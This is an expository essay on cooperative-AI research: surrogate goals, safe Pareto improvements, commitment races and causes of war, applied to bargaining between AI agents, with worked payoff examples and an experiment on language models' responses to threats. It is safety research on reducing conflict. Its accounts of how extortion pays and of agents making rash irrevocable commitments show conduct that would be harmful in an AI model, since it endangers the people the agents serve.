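*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market. If it refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100, Bob's business suffers, and neither gains anything.

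Suppose the threatener demands something worth 10 to each side, and carrying out the threat lowers the target's payoff by 100 and the threatener's by 5. The threatener's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Target gives in | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener makes a threat and always carries it out | 10, −10 | −5, −100 |
| Threatener makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

An executed threat is the worst outcome for both sides. Once the target has refused, the threatener would do better to back down and lose nothing, and a target that expects this will refuse. The threatener can avoid this by committing in advance to carry out every threat it makes. A target that knows this will give in, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. The target can also commit never to give in. A threatener that knows this will make no threat, because it would gain nothing and could lose 5.

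Each policy makes sense on its own because it works against an opponent that sees it in time to adapt. If both sides commit before either sees what the other has done, the threatener gets −5 and the target gets −100. The race to commit first also arises in ordinary bargaining, without any threat to a third party.

Refusal helps the target only by preventing threats. Once a threatener is committed to carrying out a threat if refused, the target loses 100 by refusing and only 10 by giving in. Always refusing is therefore better than always giving in only if it prevents more than nine in ten threats.

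The threatener's calculation is different. If the target gives in with probability g, a threat pays when

10g − 5(1 − g) > 0,

which means when g is above one third. The target's loss of 100 does not appear in this condition. It matters to the threatener only because a target with more to lose is more likely to give in. The best threat is therefore one that is cheap to carry out and terrible to suffer, and an accurate account of human values helps a threatener find it.

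Now suppose both sides are committed in 5% of encounters, the target gives in to a threat in another 20%, and nobody makes a threat in the rest. The target then loses an average of 0.05 × 100 = 5 per encounter to executed threats. Over 100 encounters, it loses 500 to executed threats and 200 to concessions, while the threatener gains 200 and loses 25.

With these invented figures, people lose 7 per encounter to extortion. An AI system that holds human values is still better than an indifferent one if it benefits people by more than 7 per encounter in other ways. This condition is easy to meet if the indifferent system would let everyone die, unless the threatened harm is much worse than death.

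### Surrogate goals

The main proposed remedy accepts that some threats will be made and tries to make them harmless. The agent adopts a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal, so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

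In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. If she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive. The change has the same form as Arbital's decoy against sign errors.

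In the worked example, the AI system would treat the surrogate threat as a loss of 100, and the threatener would lose 5 by carrying it out, so neither side has a reason to act differently from before. Over 100 encounters, the threatener still carries out five threats and wins 20 concessions, so its net gain is still 175. But the five executed threats no longer harm people, so people's total loss falls from 700 to 200, an average reduction of 5 per encounter. The remaining 200 comes from the concessions, which the surrogate doesn't prevent.

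Baumann lists several features that the extra goal needs. It should concern something so rare that it does not affect the agent's behaviour when nobody is making threats. Alternatively, the agent could care about the sphere only when someone makes it to carry out a threat, though it would then need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade. The harm should come in degrees, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. The change should also make threats neither more nor less attractive to the threatener. If threats became less profitable, threateners might punish the agent for adopting the surrogate goal, and they would aim the punishment at its original goals.

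### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, put the idea into a general form. They consider players who delegate a game to representatives, such as AI agents, and who cannot predict how the representatives will play it. Let Γ be the original game, Π(Γ) the outcome the representatives reach in it, and u the original players' payoffs. A changed game Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

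u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

for every player with certainty. An ordinary compromise needs some estimate of what would have happened without it. A safe Pareto improvement does not, because it is at least as good for everyone however the representatives would have played.

The main example is a dispute between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over a desert with oil. Each country can demand the desert or yield it, and each can raise an army or send only its leader. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, gaining 5 while its victim loses 5. Raising an army is therefore better whatever the other country does, so by default both countries arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war that costs each of them 3.

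Both parliaments can improve the outcome by telling their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| Choice of the representatives | Countries' payoffs by default | Payoffs the representatives play for after the change | Countries' payoffs after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
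| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields, Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives see the same payoffs as before, so they have no reason to become bolder or more timid. Only the result of a clash changes. In the game's one symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in one case in 16. Each country averages 0.75 before the change and 1 after it. The countries can tell that the change is good for them without expecting this equilibrium, because no row of the table is worse than before.

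The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, which is why the unarmed options play no part in the default game. The second is that they play two games the same way when the games differ only in the names of the options or the scale of the payoffs.

The instructions have to be public and binding, and each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives the matching one. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send its army and gain 5. A surrogate goal requires less of the threatener, because only the target has to change, but the threatener still has to believe that the target has changed. Baumann points out that convincing the threatener is difficult, because an agent that has just begun to care about platinum spheres has a strong reason to keep quiet about it.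 He suggests announcing the change before making it. He also thinks the problem may disappear for advanced AI systems that can check each other's goals by running accurate simulations.

### How the remedy can narrowly fail

The table below continues the worked example with some possible failures. The figures are only illustrations.

| Case, per 100 encounters | Executed threats that harm people | Concessions | People's total loss |
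|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | 5 | 20 | 700 |
| Surrogate goal works | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| One threat in five still targets people | 1 | 20 | 300 |
| Surrogate goal doubles the number of threats | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| All threats target people, and the AI gives in less often | 15 | 10 | 1,600 |

A threatener may ignore the surrogate goal because it does not believe the agent holds it, or because it wants to threaten both goals. Other people's interests can also give a threatener reason to target the original goal. If Alice's relatives want her to live but each has adopted a different surrogate, a death threat puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make one sphere puts pressure only on her. Baumann argues that an ignored surrogate leaves the agent no worse off, because the agent still responds to threats against its original goals as it did before.

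Making the surrogate more attractive to threaten can also make threats more profitable. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who knows better than the target what it would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to its reputation. The target then finds it hard to draw threats to the surrogate without this side effect. For instance, if the threatener loses 1 instead of 5 by carrying out a threat against the surrogate, threatening is profitable when the target gives in more than one time in 11, instead of more than one time in three. In the worked example, the surrogate would still reduce people's losses as long as the target gave in fewer than 70 times per 100 encounters.

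The last row of the table is the only one in which people would have been better off with no surrogate. When the AI system refuses surrogate threats, nobody is hurt if the threatener carries them out, but a threatener who notices that these threats rarely work will go back to threatening people. If the AI system's new habit of refusing has spread to those threats, it refuses 15 of 25, and people lose 100 each time. The threatener still makes a small profit, so it has no reason to stop.

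Oesterheld and colleagues tested how well language models can avoid such changes in behaviour. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an expensive listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They asked each model about each scenario 20 times and compared how often a model with the surrogate goal gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat.

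Simply explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked badly. Fine-tuning a model on suitable examples worked much better, and so did a method with three separate prompts. In the first, the model checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. In the second, it rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and in the third, it responded to the rewritten version. The model therefore decided whether to give in without any indication that the original threat was harmless.

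The simple prompt also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, and this kind of spillover produces the last row of the table. Fine-tuning and the three-prompt method left those responses almost unchanged. The team also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody had made a threat. The simple prompt changed the models' choices in these scenarios by more than 10% when they answered without reasoning step by step. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and the three-prompt method by at most 1% to 5%.

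The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. More importantly, the tests included no threatener who could choose between the two threats. They show that a model can treat both threats alike, which is necessary for a surrogate goal to work, but not that a threatener would switch to the harmless one.

A surrogate can also disappear, as Arbital's decoy could. An agent that others can extort with platinum spheres has a reason to stop caring about the spheres, or to protect that concern with another surrogate. If a successor drops the surrogate goal, losses in the worked example return to 700. Baumann does not think the problem is insurmountable, and suggests making the agent value its new goals for their own sake. He admits that it is unclear how to do this, and that banning all further changes might prevent good ones. An agent that chooses whole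 policies in advance might not need the fix, since it would take threats against the surrogate seriously whenever that was the best policy for its original goals.

### When agents have a reason to take part

A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off if everyone adopts it, but this does not guarantee that each agent will want to. An agent might fear that others will bargain harder if they know that a failed negotiation will be harmless. Agents might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute.

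*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies these worries in games between computer programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants choose a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants do not agree, both sides get 0. Each may insist on its favourite slot because it expects the other to yield, and then no meeting takes place.

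DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a renegotiation program. It first works out what would happen if both programs followed their original plans. If they would fail, and the other program also renegotiates and specifies the same improvement, both switch to it. In this example, they would meet in the third slot. They prove that each player prefers some program of this kind, or is at least indifferent, provided nobody expects others to punish a willingness to renegotiate.

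Under similar assumptions, they show that players are also willing to accept a minimum payoff for each side, equal to the lowest payoff that side gets anywhere on the Pareto frontier. This minimum is 1 in the meeting example. In the extortion example, the frontier contains the outcomes where nobody makes a threat or the target gives in, so the target's minimum would be −10. The target would then lose no more in a failed encounter than it would have by giving in, and its losses from such encounters would fall from 500 to 50. The proofs assume that the programs can read each other exactly and that the players choose them independently, and real agents may not meet either condition.

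DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) concentrates on the remaining gaps. One is how a safety net affects what agents demand. An agent might demand 60% of a disputed resource whether or not its opponent accepts the improvement, so the opponent loses nothing by accepting. But the agent might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the opponent would refuse. In that case, the prospect of a harmless failure has made real conflict more likely with opponents who refuse the improvement.

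An agent has a reason to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining decisions. Once it has the surrogate goal, it cares about threats against that goal and so has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If its developers fix the demands first, knowing that executed threats will not hurt them, they have less reason for restraint. DiGiovanni also warns that a sensible safety rule could prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid the system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never make it.

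Oesterheld has raised the related problem that a safe Pareto improvement, as originally defined, is better for all players than the default instructions but may not be better than every other instruction they could give. Aliceland's parliament might therefore accept that the change is better than the default and still prefer a third plan. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to solve this by looking for improvements that work whatever programs the players begin with.

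Other recent work relaxes the conditions or looks for improvements in more games. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to someone who chooses which game other people will play. That person may be able to pick a safer game without predicting how the others would play either game.

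Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let players pay each other as part of the agreement. In their version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver a payoff of −9. The drivers instead write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their choices together, and follow an agreed rule for each combination. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them really crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, so each driver's expected payoff is −2. Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the drivers' incentives stay the same and no outcome is worse for either of them. Real crashes are still possible, so a safe improvement need not remove the worst outcome. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements considerably more common and more valuable than earlier methods did.

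### How often anyone would carry out a threat

This matters only if agents sometimes carry out threats, and there are good reasons to doubt that capable agents would. A threatener who understands the payoffs should not threaten a target that can visibly commit never to give in. If it does and the target refuses, carrying out the threat would lose the threatener 5 and gain it nothing. In a single encounter, a threatener never benefits from carrying out a threat. It can benefit if doing so frightens later targets, since one extra concession worth 10 would make up for the loss, but a reputation for ruthlessness is useless against targets that have all committed to refuse.

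This argument works only if the threatener sees the target's commitment before making its own. If the threatener commits first, the same reasoning favours giving in, and if neither can see the other's commitment in time, both may commit. DiGiovanni expects that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help. But these systems, or the people directing them, might rule them out by mistake by making a crude commitment too early.

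Language models have not behaved like ideal agents when threatened. In preliminary trials by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would make a surrogate goal unnecessary if threateners knew it. But even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The team had to write special instructions to get behaviour varied enough to study.

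The 5% figure in the worked example may therefore be much too high. If both sides were committed in only one encounter in 10,000, the average harm from executed threats would be 0.01 per encounter, and the side effects of a badly made surrogate could easily outweigh the harm it prevents. At that rate, an executed threat would have to do 50,000 in harm instead of 100 to bring the average back to 5. Baumann worries about harm that large, and counts executed threats among the s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far.

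An agent can both refuse threats and deflect them. Baumann suggests that it adopt a surrogate goal before it commits to refusing. If others then try to punish it for that commitment, the punishment should target the surrogate goal.

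## Models of agents that commit to different deals

Extortion starts with an agent that sets out to harm another, but agents can also end up in a destructive fight when neither wants one and each asks only for what it considers fair. War is puzzling in the same way, because fighting harms both sides, so both would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever result the war produced.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two parties who can agree on how to divide $100 or fight for all of it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning, so it is worth 50 − 20 = $30 to each. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose A wins a fight with probability p, and fighting costs A and B shares a and b of the prize. Both then do better than fighting with any deal that gives A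 a share between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range exists because fighting is costly, and it widens as the costs rise.

Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble for its own sake and that the parties can divide the prize as finely as they like. If both assumptions hold, something else must explain a fight.

### Private information

Suppose each side is certain it would win. Each then values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one side knows something the other does not. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side even odds. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but if it had announced how good its troops were, Russia would have had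 no reason to believe it.

The parties can also agree about their strength and still misjudge each other's resolve. Suppose A makes one final offer and does not know whether a fight would cost B $20 or $40. B will accept $30 in the first case and $10 in the second. A can offer $30 and keep $70 for certain. Or it can offer $10, which leaves it with $90 if B's cost is high and with a fight worth $30 if B's cost is low. If r is the chance that B's cost is high, the lower offer is better for A when

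90r + 30(1 − r) > 70,

which means when r is above two-thirds. At r = 0.75, A gains $5 on average by accepting a one-in-four chance of war.

A could ask B about its costs, but B would claim they were low even if they were high. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say this whether or not it meant to fight.

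Mobilising troops is more convincing because a less resolute country would be reluctant to do it, but this is partly because it creates a real risk of war. Fearon concludes that costly signals do not in general remove the danger of miscalculation and may increase it. In such cases, trying to reach a deal can make a fight more likely.

### Settlements that do not bind

AI systems that could inspect each other's code might have fewer secrets than governments do. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough to prevent conflict. In many long civil wars, both sides understand each other's strength well after a few years and go on fighting. Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

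Powell's explanation is that parties may see a deal they both prefer to war and still be unable to bind themselves to it. One such case is a shift in power. A country that is weak now but will soon be strong can offer its rival generous terms for the future, but it will have no reason to honour them once it is strong. The rival can foresee this and may attack while it still has the advantage. In Powell's simplest version, the countries care almost as much about the future as about the present, and a war destroys a share d of what they are fighting over. The declining country attacks if the rising country's chance of victory is about to increase by an amount Δ such that

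Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, an expected rise of more than 25 percentage points in a rival's chance of winning is enough to give a state reason to attack now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to states racing to build AI far more capable than people, and argues that a state about to fall behind might strike before its rival succeeds.

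Some disputes are over something that can't be divided. Powell shows that this doesn't by itself prevent a deal, because the parties can draw lots. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda adapts the idea to AI in an example it calls simulated conflict. Two countries dispute a territory and both trust the same war simulator. They run it to find each side's chance of winning, then award the territory by a lottery with those odds.

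Suppose that the territory is worth 100 to each country, that North would win a war 70% of the time, and that a war would cost each country 20.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 10 |
| Draw at odds of 70 to 30, before the result | 70 | 30 |
| North wins the draw and South accepts | 100 | 0 |
| North wins the draw and South goes to war anyway | 50 | 10 |

Both countries gain 20 on average by agreeing to the draw. But if South loses the draw, it can get 10 by fighting and nothing by accepting, so it has a reason to fight. North has an even stronger reason if it loses. Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway. Without outside enforcement, both countries would be willing to accept a loss only if war cost South more than 30 and North more than 70.

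The countries must also agree on the odds. Each would gain by overstating its strength to the simulator, and a country with a secret weapon might accept worse odds rather than reveal it. The agenda therefore concludes that private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments are still the most plausible explanations of war between rational parties.

These two causes explain why deals fail, but they give little reason to think that trying for a deal is worse than not trying. Apart from the effects of costly signals, a war that follows failed talks might well have happened without them. With the next causes, the agents' own rules for cooperating can produce the fight.

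### Two fair shares that add up to too much

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in an all-out war.

Both solutions are standard definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose A and B divide ten units of a resource, and B can use at most six. The Nash solution gives them five units each, because 5 × 5 is the largest possible product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.25 units and B 3.75, which is 62.5% of the most each could use.

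If A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B follows the Nash rule, their demands add up to 11.25 units. Each also sees the other as a bully, since A thinks B deserves only 3.75 units and B thinks A deserves only 5. If they swap rules, their demands add up to 8.75 units, and at worst 1.25 units go to waste. So whether two reasonable rules clash can depend on which agent follows which rule.

Developers could create this problem without noticing it. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, considers two teams that each train a population of agents to treat one another fairly. When the same players repeat a game indefinitely, many different divisions can be equilibria, provided that each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone and that both threaten long punishments for any departure. The two populations may settle on different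 divisions. Each agent then behaves well within its own population, but agents from different populations may still punish each other when they meet. Separately trained agents have had this kind of problem in a simple game called Bach or Stravinsky.

Appeals to fairness do not always settle which deal the players should choose. In Clifton's version of Chicken with unequal payoffs, taking turns gives the players 1.75 and 0.5 on average. To make the payoffs equal, they would have to play one outcome twelve times for every seven times they played the other. The player with 0.5 might argue for even more because it can hurt its opponent more than its opponent can hurt it. But both players want to avoid a crash, and Clifton hopes that they would reach some agreement if they could talk before the game.

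### Different beliefs about the same threat

Agents can share an idea of fairness and still fight because they started with different beliefs. Clifton's example is a threat that may or may not be a bluff. With the payoffs from the earlier extortion example, the target loses 10 by giving in and 100 if the threatener carries out the threat. The target should give in if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the threatener is really committed.

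A committed threatener makes a threat only if it expects the target to give in. Suppose it thinks the target puts the chance that the commitment is real at 30%, but the target actually puts it at 5%. The threatener makes its threat, the target refuses, and both get their worst outcome. If both had started from 5% and known it, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and made no threat.

More intelligence may not remove such differences. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the available evidence often fits many different models of another agent, especially when that agent has reasons to hide what it is like. Clifton suggests that developers agree in advance on how their agents will form a shared estimate from evidence that both have seen. Averaging the estimates that the agents report would not work, because the target of a threat would report a low figure to make threats look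 useless.

A commenter on Clifton's post replies that this is one case of a more general problem: agents do not know enough about their partners. The commenter expects a fairly good result if even one agent knows the other well. That is true of the example, where a threatener who knew the target's real estimate would have made no threat. It is less clear that knowledge would help the two agents with different fairness rules, because they might understand each other perfectly but already have committed to fighting.

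### The division of ten

In Powell's model, countries fight because they cannot commit to a deal. Agents that can commit may also fight, because they may commit to incompatible deals. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists incompatible commitments as a separate cause of conflict, and says they could lead to catastrophe even between AI systems that faithfully serve the people who built them.

Suppose two agents can divide a gain of 10. Before they meet, each has committed itself with chance q to taking 6, and neither knows what the other has done. If neither agent has made the commitment, they take 5 each. If only one has, it gets 6 and the other accepts 4. If both have, their demands exceed the total by 2, and they fight and lose 20 each. The chance that both are committed is q², so the expected joint result is

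10(1 − q²) − 40q² = 10 − 50q².

A clean failure gives 0. The expected result falls below that when q² is above one-fifth, which means when q is above about 0.45.

Now suppose that two committed agents leave with nothing instead of fighting. The expected joint result is then 10(1 − q²), which is never below 0, even if both agents always demand 6.

| Chance that each agent is committed (q) | Chance of a clash (q²) | Joint result if a clash means a fight | Joint result if a clash means no deal |
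|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.45 | 20% | −0.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.6 | 36% | −8.0 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 100% | −40.0 | 0 |

As in the earlier game of dividing 6 units, a missed deal is worse than no attempt only if a fight follows it.

The threshold of 0.45 also assumes that the two agents commit independently. Two copies of one model, or two systems whose developers followed the same advice, might tend to commit in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, either both commit or neither does, and the expected result is 10 − 50q, which is negative when q is above 0.2.

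Sensible agents that knew the payoffs would commit less often. If the other agent commits with probability q, a committed agent expects 6(1 − q) − 20q and an uncommitted one expects 5(1 − q) + 4q, so committing is better only when q is below 0.04. If both agents know these figures and are equally likely to commit, q settles at 0.04, they clash about once in 600 encounters, and their joint payoff averages 9.92. As in Chicken, informed agents are careful because a clash is so harmful.

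The danger in this example therefore comes mainly from agents that misjudge each other. An agent that believes its partner has less than a 4% chance of being committed will commit every time. If both believe this, they make the same calculation as the careful agents but from a wrong estimate of q, so both commit and they always fight.

### Why agents might race to commit

As with threats, an agent gains by committing first, so it might commit before it has a good estimate. Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their choices are both bullies and cowards. They impose commitments on others when they expect them to yield, and they yield to commitments that others have already made. Each agent therefore wants to commit as soon as possible.

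For Kokotajlo, the agent that commits first is the one that knows less about the other when it commits, even if it commits later in time. An agent that studies its partner closely may find a commitment it must give way to, and it can avoid this by committing before it learns about the partner. Both agents would do better if both learned more before deciding, but each has a reason to decide early, when it knows little and is most likely to choose badly.

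Kokotajlo compares the result with a clean failure. If an AI system with the right values got into fights with other powerful systems because of its early commitments, he writes, "We'd wish we built a paperclip maximizer instead." He does not think disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he introduces his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", though he later added that they had held up over time.

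Some readers object that no intelligent system would make such a foolish commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the system might make it early, before it was wise enough to see the danger. Others point out that costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system could do so by changing its own code. For example, a friend of his used to threaten as a toddler to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she could not make herself do it. Kokotajlo shares the hope that any system rash enough to enter such a race would make too many other mistakes to be dangerous, but he does not want to rely on it.

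*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent system could escape the race by refusing to simulate the other side until it had made its own commitment. Its author later found a possibly fatal flaw, leaving the more modest claim that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster. Even that would help a good deal. If a clash in the division of ten cost each agent 2, the size of the overlap, instead of 20, the expected joint result would be 10 − 14q², which would stay above zero until each agent's chance of being committed, q, reached about 85%.

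Transparency can hinder commitment or help it. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda gives the example of a country that watches another closely and notices it building a doomsday device before the device can serve as a commitment. But a driver in Chicken gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver cannot see it. The agenda leaves open which effect is stronger.

In the division of ten, the outcome depends largely on what the agents can see and when. If each can see the other preparing to commit, they can stop and talk before either is bound. If each can see a commitment as soon as the other makes it, the later agent will accept 4 and they will not fight, but both have more reason to hurry. The worst case is when commitments become visible only after a delay, and each agent expects the other to see its commitment in time but neither does.

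Restricting what agents can commit to might also calm the race. The agenda points out that laws usually don't let someone who makes a threat publicly ask to be imprisoned if they fail to carry it out. The same laws enforce contracts, which have made trade easier and helped people cooperate over long periods. A commitment to take 6 binds one agent to a demand the other has never accepted, while a contract binds both parties to a settlement they chose together, which is what Powell's countries lack.

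### Agreeing on the game before playing it

*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes that agents first agree on a description of their situation and then use it to find a deal. Each agent reports its own model of the game, including the possible outcomes and what they are worth to each side. If the reports are close enough, the agents combine them. They then apply a rule to the combined model, such as choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and act on the result.

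Clifton illustrates this with a noisy version of Chicken. Each agent sees the payoffs with a random error and aims for the equilibrium that looks best for the pair. The errors sometimes lead them to aim for different equilibria, and a quarter of the time both drive on and crash. With the new procedure, they exchange their payoff tables and both use the average, so they choose the same equilibrium.

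An agent could exaggerate its payoffs to get a better deal. To discourage this, each agent refuses to combine the reports if they differ by more than a set limit. But honest reports sometimes differ by that much too, so discouraging exaggeration means accepting that honest agents will sometimes fall back on their original plans and may crash.

The procedure gives the agents a shared model, but the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that it does not remove rival commitments. Two agents could agree that they have 10 to divide and that each would lose 20 in a fight, and both could still be committed to taking 6. They also need the same rule for choosing an outcome once they have the model. Clifton thinks the procedure would at least give developers a clear target when they try to agree on such rules.

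Using a shared model could also make matters worse, because following the model sometimes risks war. For example, agents that underestimate the chance of a false alarm might agree to put nuclear weapons on a sensitive trigger because they expect never to use them. Training an agent to write down explicit goals and maximise them in negotiations might also encourage it to do the same elsewhere, which could be dangerous if its goals were slightly wrong.

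### Design choices that raise the danger

The models suggest three choices for developers to avoid. One is letting a system make early, irrevocable commitments. An agent that has committed to taking 6 cannot act on anything it learns later, including that its partner has made the same commitment. A commitment that lapses when it conflicts with another agent's would be safer but a weaker bargaining tool, so a developer may not want to be the only one to adopt it.

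Agents can also commit to different deals when each developer settles on a fairness rule separately. Testing a system with copies of itself will not reveal the problem, because the copies share the same rule. Clifton suggests that developers could build one agent together or choose their agents as a matching set. The option that requires the least cooperation between competitors is to agree only on the bargaining procedure their agents will use when a clash would do the most harm.

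The third is to give a system a harmful fallback, such as a policy of punishing anyone who rejects its terms. In the division of ten, the size of the loss from a clash determines how often agents can commit before trying to make a deal becomes worse than leaving each other alone.

| Loss to each agent in a clash | Joint result falls below zero when q is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 2 | 0.85 |
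| 20 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.16 |

A developer might still choose a harsh fallback because it deters others from making large demands, and well-informed agents may rarely use it. But an agent whose commitments were fixed before it met its partner cannot become more careful when a fight would be more harmful. Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements are meant to keep the deterrent while making its use less harmful.

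## Models of punishment set off by error

Agents also use punishment to protect deals that both want. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain from helping each other, but the farmer who gets help today has no selfish reason to return it tomorrow. His neighbour expects this and stays at home, and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the story as a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after the other.

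If the farmers expect to be neighbours for years, each can respond to being let down this year by refusing to help the next. This gives both a reason to cooperate, provided they don't know which harvest will be the last. If they knew, neither would help in the final year, because a refusal could not be punished later. They would then have no reason to help the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

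With the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is worthwhile only if the agents care enough about later rounds. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. It may be below 1 because the agent is impatient or because the interaction might end. The strictest punishment rule is grim trigger, under which an agent cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects for ever. Defecting against this rule gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. Weighted by δ, those later losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is worthwhile when δ is at least 0.5.

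### What one error does

Grim trigger works well only if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose each agent does the opposite of what it intended in 1% of rounds. At least one of them then errs in about 2% of rounds, so cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average. After that, both permanently get about 1 per round.

Tit-for-tat is milder because it punishes a single defection only once. An agent using it starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. But two such agents also copy each other's punishments. If A defects by accident, B defects in the next round while A cooperates, then A defects while B cooperates, and so on. They take turns getting 5 and 0 until another error either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. Over a long game they spend a quarter of the rounds in each cell of the payoff table, so each averages (3 + 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2.25. Murase and Baek (2020) point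 out in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* that two agents choosing at random would do just as well. The average is the same for any error rate between zero and one half, and rarer errors only delay the decline.

Misreading a move can do the same damage as making the wrong one. If B mistakes A's cooperation for a defection and retaliates, A sees an unprovoked attack. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists punishment for falsely detected defections among the causes of conflict, and gives the example of the missile alarm that Petrov judged to be false.

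These losses are large, but noise alone doesn't leave a pair worse off than a clean failure would under either rule. Agents that never cooperate get 1 point per round, and a grim-trigger pair gets about the same after its 50 or so better rounds. At worst, the victim of an error in the first round ends up one point behind an agent that never cooperates.

*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) gives figures for a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players take turns, 5% of moves go wrong and a game lasts about 100 rounds. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff and raises its partner's by a larger amount. After its partner defects, the Forgiver rule defects once and then cooperates again, even if the partner has defected a second time.

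| Rule | Total payoff with a partner using the same rule | Total payoff with a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Grim trigger | 28.1 | 9.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 104.5 | 5.1 |
| Forgiver | 174.8 | −36.1 |
| Always cooperate | 190.0 | −80.0 |

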